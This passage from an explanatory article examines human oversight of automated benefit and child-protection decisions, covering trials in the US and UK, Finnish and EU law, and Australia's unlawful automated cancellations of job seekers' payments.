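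Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the control group. The teams with the score did not investigate more families, but they chose better which ones to investigate. They did not simply pick the highest scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score summed up the family's history, leaving more time to discuss the current allegation and what had changed at home. The gains were concentrated in the more complex reports, including those where the workers had said they were unsure.

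In the trial, software did the routine reading and people used the time saved on hard cases, which is close to what automation was originally supposed to achieve. This was easier because the workers had information the algorithm lacked and discussed each family as a group. Unlike Australian aged care assessors, they could also disagree with the score.

Grimon and Mills estimated that the teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They used modelling for this comparison because the law and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone. They also found smaller gaps in harm between children of different ethnic and income groups, but these estimates were not statistically significant.

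Benefits work differs from child protection, where a team cannot visit every family and has to choose among them without a list of correct answers. A benefits official, often working alone, has to apply a legal test to one claimant, who is entitled to the right result regardless of how other cases are decided.

### Caseloads, targets and the claimant

In the SNAP experiment, a suggestion appeared automatically beside every question, but in a real office caseworkers have to decide to ask for one. Nava also ran a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot. They sent an average of 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week, and use declined over time.

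Nava Labs, the company's research division, lists the reasons caseworkers gave for not using the chatbot. Some forgot it existed because they checked benefits only once or twice a month. Others worried that its rules were out of date, wanted local information it did not have, or felt they already knew the answer. Consulting the chatbot only when unsure would protect caseworkers from bad advice on easy questions, but it would not help those who are sure of a wrong answer. On the hard questions, the control group was wrong 78% of the time. People who consult a chatbot only when they feel uncertain can make confident mistakes, as can a model that refers cases only when its confidence falls below a threshold.

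The experiments also leave out time pressure, since none of the SNAP caseworkers had a queue of claims to get through after the 45 questions. For staff whose managers measure output or speed, like Brazil's pension officials and Indiana's call-centre workers, accepting a suggestion is much quicker than rejecting it, which means finding the rule and perhaps writing down a reason. The results from Los Angeles may therefore understate how often busy officials would accept wrong advice. Even without a queue, 37% of the participants failed an attention check. The researchers kept their answers in the main results because they thought the failures reflected the demands on caseworkers' attention.

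No claimant was present in these experiments either. Each question listed the client's age, disability status and other relevant facts on screen. In an interview, the caseworker has to find out those facts from someone who may be upset, may not know which of them matter, and may never get the chance to mention them. Nava's chatbot scored 85% on a set of multiple-choice questions and 76% on open-ended versions of the same questions, so it was less accurate without answer options. A claimant's presence might also help, because an official who is about to refuse someone face to face can hear an objection at once and reconsider. None of these experiments gave participants that chance.

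Having someone else check AI advice first can protect a busy adviser. Citizens Advice, a British charity that helps people with benefits, debt and housing, tested an AI assistant called Caddy in six local offices for four to six weeks. Stanford Law School reports that under the pilot's rules, clients always speak to a person and a supervisor reviews every answer the AI produces. In early trial results, 80% of the answers were good enough to pass to advisers without changes.

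If supervisors were the judges, that figure leaves out any mistakes they failed to notice, and the Los Angeles results suggest that such mistakes could be common on difficult questions. Reviewing answers also takes up the time of the most experienced staff. If advisers sent Caddy 100 questions a day and each review took three minutes, supervisors would spend five hours a day on reviews, time they could otherwise give to clients whose problems no one else in the office can solve.

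## Finland, the European Union and Australia: laws that reserve judgement for officials

Citizens Advice chose to have a supervisor check every answer its AI assistant produced, but some laws require a person to be involved. Finnish agencies may automate a decision only if it needs no individual judgement or an official has already made that judgement. European Union law restricts decisions that software makes alone, and from December 2027 it will require human oversight of AI systems used for benefits. In 2022 Australia's Parliament gave officials discretion over whether to cancel job seekers' payments, but the software went on cancelling them automatically for more than two years.

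### Finland's test for automation

Finnish agencies were already automating decisions when Parliament approved general rules on the practice in February 2023. According to *Automated decision-making*, a page published by the Finnish pension insurer Varma, the rules took effect on 1 May 2023, with an 18-month transition period for existing systems.

An agency may let software decide a matter if nothing in it needs case-by-case consideration. If part of it does, an official must consider that part first, and the software may then complete the decision. Suppose the hotel cleaner from the first section claimed an income-tested benefit under these rules. An official would have to decide whether the cousin who shares the flat belongs to the cleaner's household, and which weeks' pay to count. The software could then calculate the amount and issue the decision.

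The law covers only software that follows rules written by people, according to a Lund University presentation on the bill. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, says it does not use learning AI for automated decisions. Varma automates decisions on old-age pensions, which depend mainly on age and recorded earnings. A disability pension would usually need an official to weigh the medical evidence.

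Finnish agencies must tell people when software has decided their case, and anyone who receives a negative decision can ask for a person to review it. According to the Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making*, the centre issues a separate decision for each type of matter it automates, setting out the grounds and the laws that apply. A Finnish claimant should therefore find it easier to learn which rule led to a refusal than a claimant in Brazil, where the INSS had no full description of its software's rules.

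A weakness of the test is that the agency decides in advance which facts need consideration. An official will see the cleaner's case only if someone foresaw that cousins might share a flat without sharing a household and added a question about it to the form. Otherwise the claim looks routine and the cleaner has to notice the mistake. According to the University of Helsinki's *Empowering Citizens*, Riikka Koulu and Terhi Esko, who studied the statements submitted while the government was drafting the law, argue that digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers.

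### Judgement in a mass-processing office

Sending a case to an official helps only if the official can find out what is unusual about it. Tuomola and Saikkonen (2026), in *Challenges for individual assessment in digitalised welfare administration*, examined this problem in basic social assistance, Finland's payment of last resort. Municipal welfare offices ran it until 2017, when the government moved it to Kela, the national social insurance institution. By 2022, people were submitting about 80% of applications online. Software calculates the amounts, but Kela's benefits officers check the information and make the decisions, so the study covers officials who work through a screen rather than fully automated decisions.

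Tuomola and Saikkonen concentrated on penalties for people who refuse work or training without a valid reason. Officers could reduce the payment by up to 20%, or up to 40% for repeated refusals, for no more than two months at a time. The law allows a reduction only if the person can still live a dignified life and the reduction is not otherwise unreasonable, so these decisions depend more on personal circumstances than most benefit decisions do.

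The researchers compared three government bills and six versions of Kela's guidelines, which Kela had updated 288 times by July 2025.

| Guidelines | Instruction to officers | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | The reduction may be smaller if 20% or 40% is unreasonable | Did not explain how to judge this |
| 2018 | Copy the reduced amount into later decisions by default | Conflicted with the two-month limit |
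| 2021 and 2022 | Consider each case with special care | Defined neglect so broadly that almost any inaction could count |
| August 2023 | Use discretion, and hear the claimant in writing only | Dropped the instructions on smaller reductions |

By 2023 the guidelines emphasised discretion more than ever, yet reductions rose significantly that year and followed the fixed rates of 20% and 40%. Tuomola and Saikkonen conclude that officers' discretion may be largely symbolic.

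They argue that trying to preserve discretion in a system built for mass processing can undermine both individual assessment and accountability. Suppose two officers each consider the case of a man who missed a training course because he was caring for a sick parent, but his form does not mention the parent. Neither officer can assess his circumstances properly without that fact. If one reduces his payment and the other does not, a supervisor cannot easily say who was wrong, since "unreasonable" has no fixed meaning. A strict rule would at least have given the same result both times, and a social worker who knew him might have made the right decision. Kela's software could in principle help managers check such decisions for consistency, but the researchers found no evidence that Kela used it that way.

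A 2022 bill was intended to fix this by requiring officers to consult social services before a 40% reduction. Officers still make the final decision, and the consultation takes up some of the time that centralisation was meant to save.

The study is better evidence about the guidelines than about officers' decisions. Tuomola and Saikkonen did not read case files or watch officers at work, and something other than the guidelines may have caused the rise in reductions. They cite earlier research that reductions became much more common after the move from municipal offices to Kela. That increase fits their argument but could also reflect stricter enforcement of the same law.

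### Article 22 and a credit score

EU law separately limits automation in all member states. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a benefit has such effects.

Article 22 of the GDPR has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on the person's explicit consent, or authorised by EU or national law. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. When a law authorises the decision, as Finland's does, the GDPR requires suitable safeguards but leaves the details to legislators. A benefit claimant's right to reach a person therefore depends largely on national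 law.

The word "solely" could also let an agency avoid the rule by having an official approve whatever the software proposes. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA refused to disclose how it weighted the factors behind the score, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no effective remedy, because SCHUFA would not have counted as the decision-maker and the bank did not know how the score worked.

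The same reasoning could apply to benefits. The Dutch grant officials of the early 1980s pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal, so they would probably count as drawing strongly on it. The American child protection teams in Grimon and Mills's trial probably would not, because they discussed each family and often departed from the score. Many agencies fall between these examples, and the court did not say how often officials must disagree with a system for the decision to count as their own.

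### The AI Act's oversight duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more detailed. Its list of high-risk systems includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Under Article 26, agencies that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

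As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the postponement covers systems that control access to essential services.

| Benefits system | When the duties apply |
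|---|---|
| High-risk AI introduced on or after 2 December 2027 | From its introduction |
| High-risk AI already in use, then significantly redesigned | From the redesign, if that is on or after 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI already in use and not significantly changed | By 2 August 2030 |
| Software that only carries out rules written by people | Generally not covered |

The last row matters most for the systems in the earlier sections, because most of them follow fixed rules. The Act applies to software that infers how to produce its results. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out operations people have fully defined, although some expert systems count as AI. A means test like Universal Credit's monthly calculation would probably fall outside the Act. In Finland, the 2023 rules fill much of this gap.

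The 2026 regulation also weakened a general training duty. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. A separate, stricter duty to give overseers of high-risk systems the necessary training does not bind agencies before December 2027.

### Green's case against oversight duties

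Ben Green, an American scholar of government algorithms, argues that oversight duties can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, such as noticing an algorithm's mistakes. He also argued that the policies make flawed systems easier to adopt, because they reassure lawmakers that an official will check the results. When the system fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

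Suppose an agency's old procedure wrongly refused 40 of every 1,000 claims. A new model wrongly refuses 100, and the officials who check its refusals correct ten, leaving 90 errors, 50 more than before. The oversight duty has indirectly caused those 50 extra wrongful refusals if lawmakers would have rejected the model without the promise of human checks, but it has prevented ten if they would have adopted the model anyway. Green's argument therefore depends on what lawmakers would otherwise have done, which is hard to establish in any real case.

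Green proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public and its representatives would review this evidence before the agency could go ahead.

One reply is that people's performance depends on the conditions they work in. Grimon and Mills's teams, for example, worked in favourable conditions and made good use of their score. This result fits Green's proposal, since an agency with similar evidence could present it for approval, but it counts against assuming that oversight usually fails.

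Removing officials' power to correct automated decisions also has drawbacks, as the Ombudsman found in Australian aged care. Officials who catch only one mistake in ten still help the people whose claims they correct.

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux agrees that overseers can fail through incompetence or bad incentives, and proposes designing oversight on the assumption that they might, for example by having several people decide together and limiting how long anyone serves as an overseer. Green's preferred check, approval by institutions, can also fail, as it did when ministers approved Robodebt.

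The AI Act addresses part of Green's criticism by requiring trained overseers with the authority to reject a result. However, knowing about automation bias does not necessarily prevent it, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. An agency could measure the share its officials catch by mixing refusals it knows to be wrong into their normal work. If they caught only a few, an official's signature on each refusal would offer claimants little protection.

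### When "must" became "may"

Australia's system of penalties for job seekers failed more simply, because for two years no official exercised the judgement that the law required. Since 2018 the Targeted Compliance Framework has penalised people on unemployment benefit who do not meet requirements such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Most deal with a private employment service provider, which can record a demerit if they miss a requirement without a valid reason. After five demerits, Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, assesses whether the person is capable of meeting the requirements. Those it finds capable enter the "Penalty Zone", where a first failure costs one week's payment and a second costs two. A third cancels the payment, and the person has to wait four weeks and apply again.

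Until April 2022, officials had to cancel the payment if someone had no reasonable excuse for the third failure. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so that officials could choose not to cancel it when cancelling was not an appropriate response. In its explanation of the bill, the government gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

| Step | Law from April 2022 | What happened |
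|---|---|---|
| Did the person have a reasonable excuse? | An official decides | An official decided |
| If not, is cancellation appropriate? | An official decides | Nobody considered it |
| Cancel the payment | Only if the official chooses to | The software cancelled it as soon as the official recorded that there was no excuse |

The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) that these cancellations were unlawful. An official took part in every case, so checking only whether a person was involved would not have revealed the problem. Aged care had the opposite problem, as the software kept an override button after the government had removed assessors' power to use it.

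The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), responsible for the framework, had treated the amendment as a way to support existing practice. Its policy team assumed the legal team knew how the automation worked, and the legal team assumed the policy team understood the effect of the new wording. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" in April 2021 and called a meeting on the bill "critically important". DEWR replied that it expected no change to existing processes, and the Ombudsman found no record of further concerns after that.

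Quality checks did not find the problem either. DEWR tested whether its software followed its own business rules, but the Ombudsman could not establish that anyone tested it against the law. Outside lawyers noticed the risk in September 2023, while advising on something else. DEWR received draft advice in March 2024 but did not pause the cancellations until July, almost ten months after the first warning.

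### The people affected and their compensation

The Ombudsman's figures cover 985 cancellations affecting 964 people between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024. First Nations people made up 46% of this group, but on average only 16% of people using the employment services. About a quarter of the group had at least one recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or a cognitive impairment. Many of the people who most needed someone to consider their circumstances therefore lost their income without anyone doing so.

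DEWR decided to compensate only those whose payments would have continued if officials had used their discretion properly. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964, and Services Australia had paid 604 of them a total of A$872,964, an average of about A$1,445. Four weeks of benefit at the lowest standard rate in 2025 was A$1,430, so the average payment roughly replaced the lost benefit.

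The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025) concluded that this approach was neither fair nor reasonable. People who wanted to dispute a refusal of compensation had to find evidence about events up to three years earlier. Those who had borrowed money or paid penalties on late bills had to make a separate claim. DEWR argued that the compensation scheme required it to establish each person's actual loss. This argument has some merit, since a person who had just started a full-time job may have lost nothing. But the department's own delay made losses hard to prove, and, as in Robodebt, people had to do extra work because of a government mistake.

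The investigation also showed how much officials can learn by talking to people. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 alleged failures by people in the Penalty Zone and rejected 27% of them after a conversation. The most common reasons were medical problems and confusion about the requirement. In three months of 2024, it found that 51% of the people it assessed were unable to meet the job plans their providers had approved. In 60% of those cases, the main reason was information the person had not disclosed before.

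The people who disclosed something new had to tell an official they had never met, and the Ombudsman observed that the outcome depended heavily on how well they could speak up for themselves. In the Penalty Zone, software also suspended payments as soon as a provider recorded a failure, before any conversation. People outside the zone had five working days to respond first. The 27% therefore suggests that many people temporarily lost their income over failures that officials later rejected.

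People also could not ask for a review of the five demerits or the capability assessment that together put them in the Penalty Zone. They could appeal against the cancellation, but the letter gave no detailed reasons and mentioned the right to review in small print. An appeal can also take far too long for someone with no income. *An Australian's Struggle for Support in a System Primed to Punish* (O'Donovan, 2026) describes a man whose unemployment benefit the agency cancelled in July 2025, two days after granting it, because he had not agreed a job plan in time. The tribunal did not decide his case until July 2026.

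### Penalties resume

In December 2025, DEWR promised in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* that human decision-makers would consider people's circumstances, including risk of homelessness and experience of family violence, before reducing or cancelling their payments for failing to meet requirements. In August 2026, the department's head, Simon Duggan, confirmed in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that the type of cancellation the Ombudsman had found unlawful would stay paused until these safeguards were ready. He expected them to be ready in the first quarter of 2027.

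Two other penalties resumed on 26 October 2026. One cancels the payment of someone who does not reconnect with employment services within four weeks of a suspension, and the other suspends payments for refusing work. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) and other welfare groups jointly said that the department had left important questions about lawful decisions unanswered. They also said that the government had cancelled more than 80,000 payments under the same cancellation rules in a single year before the pause. Spending half an hour on each of 80,000 cases would take officials 40,000 hours, or about a year's work for 25 full-time staff.

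According to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026), the government has invited more than 50,000 people to apply for compensation, over 50 times the number in the Ombudsman's investigation. DEWR is sending the invitations in batches to those it thinks most likely to qualify, but recipients still have to make a claim, and an invitation does not establish that they are owed money.

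Parliament had also required DEWR in 2022 to create a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on fairness, transparency and accessibility for job seekers who use online services. The department consulted the public on a draft in September 2026, more than four years later, and was still considering the responses in late October.

When officials begin deciding cancellations in 2027, DEWR could publish how often they find no reasonable excuse but still leave the payment in place. The old software never left a payment in place in such cases. If officials rarely do so either, their new discretion may be as symbolic as Tuomola and Saikkonen suspect Kela's is, unless their records show that they considered each person's circumstances and had good grounds to cancel.
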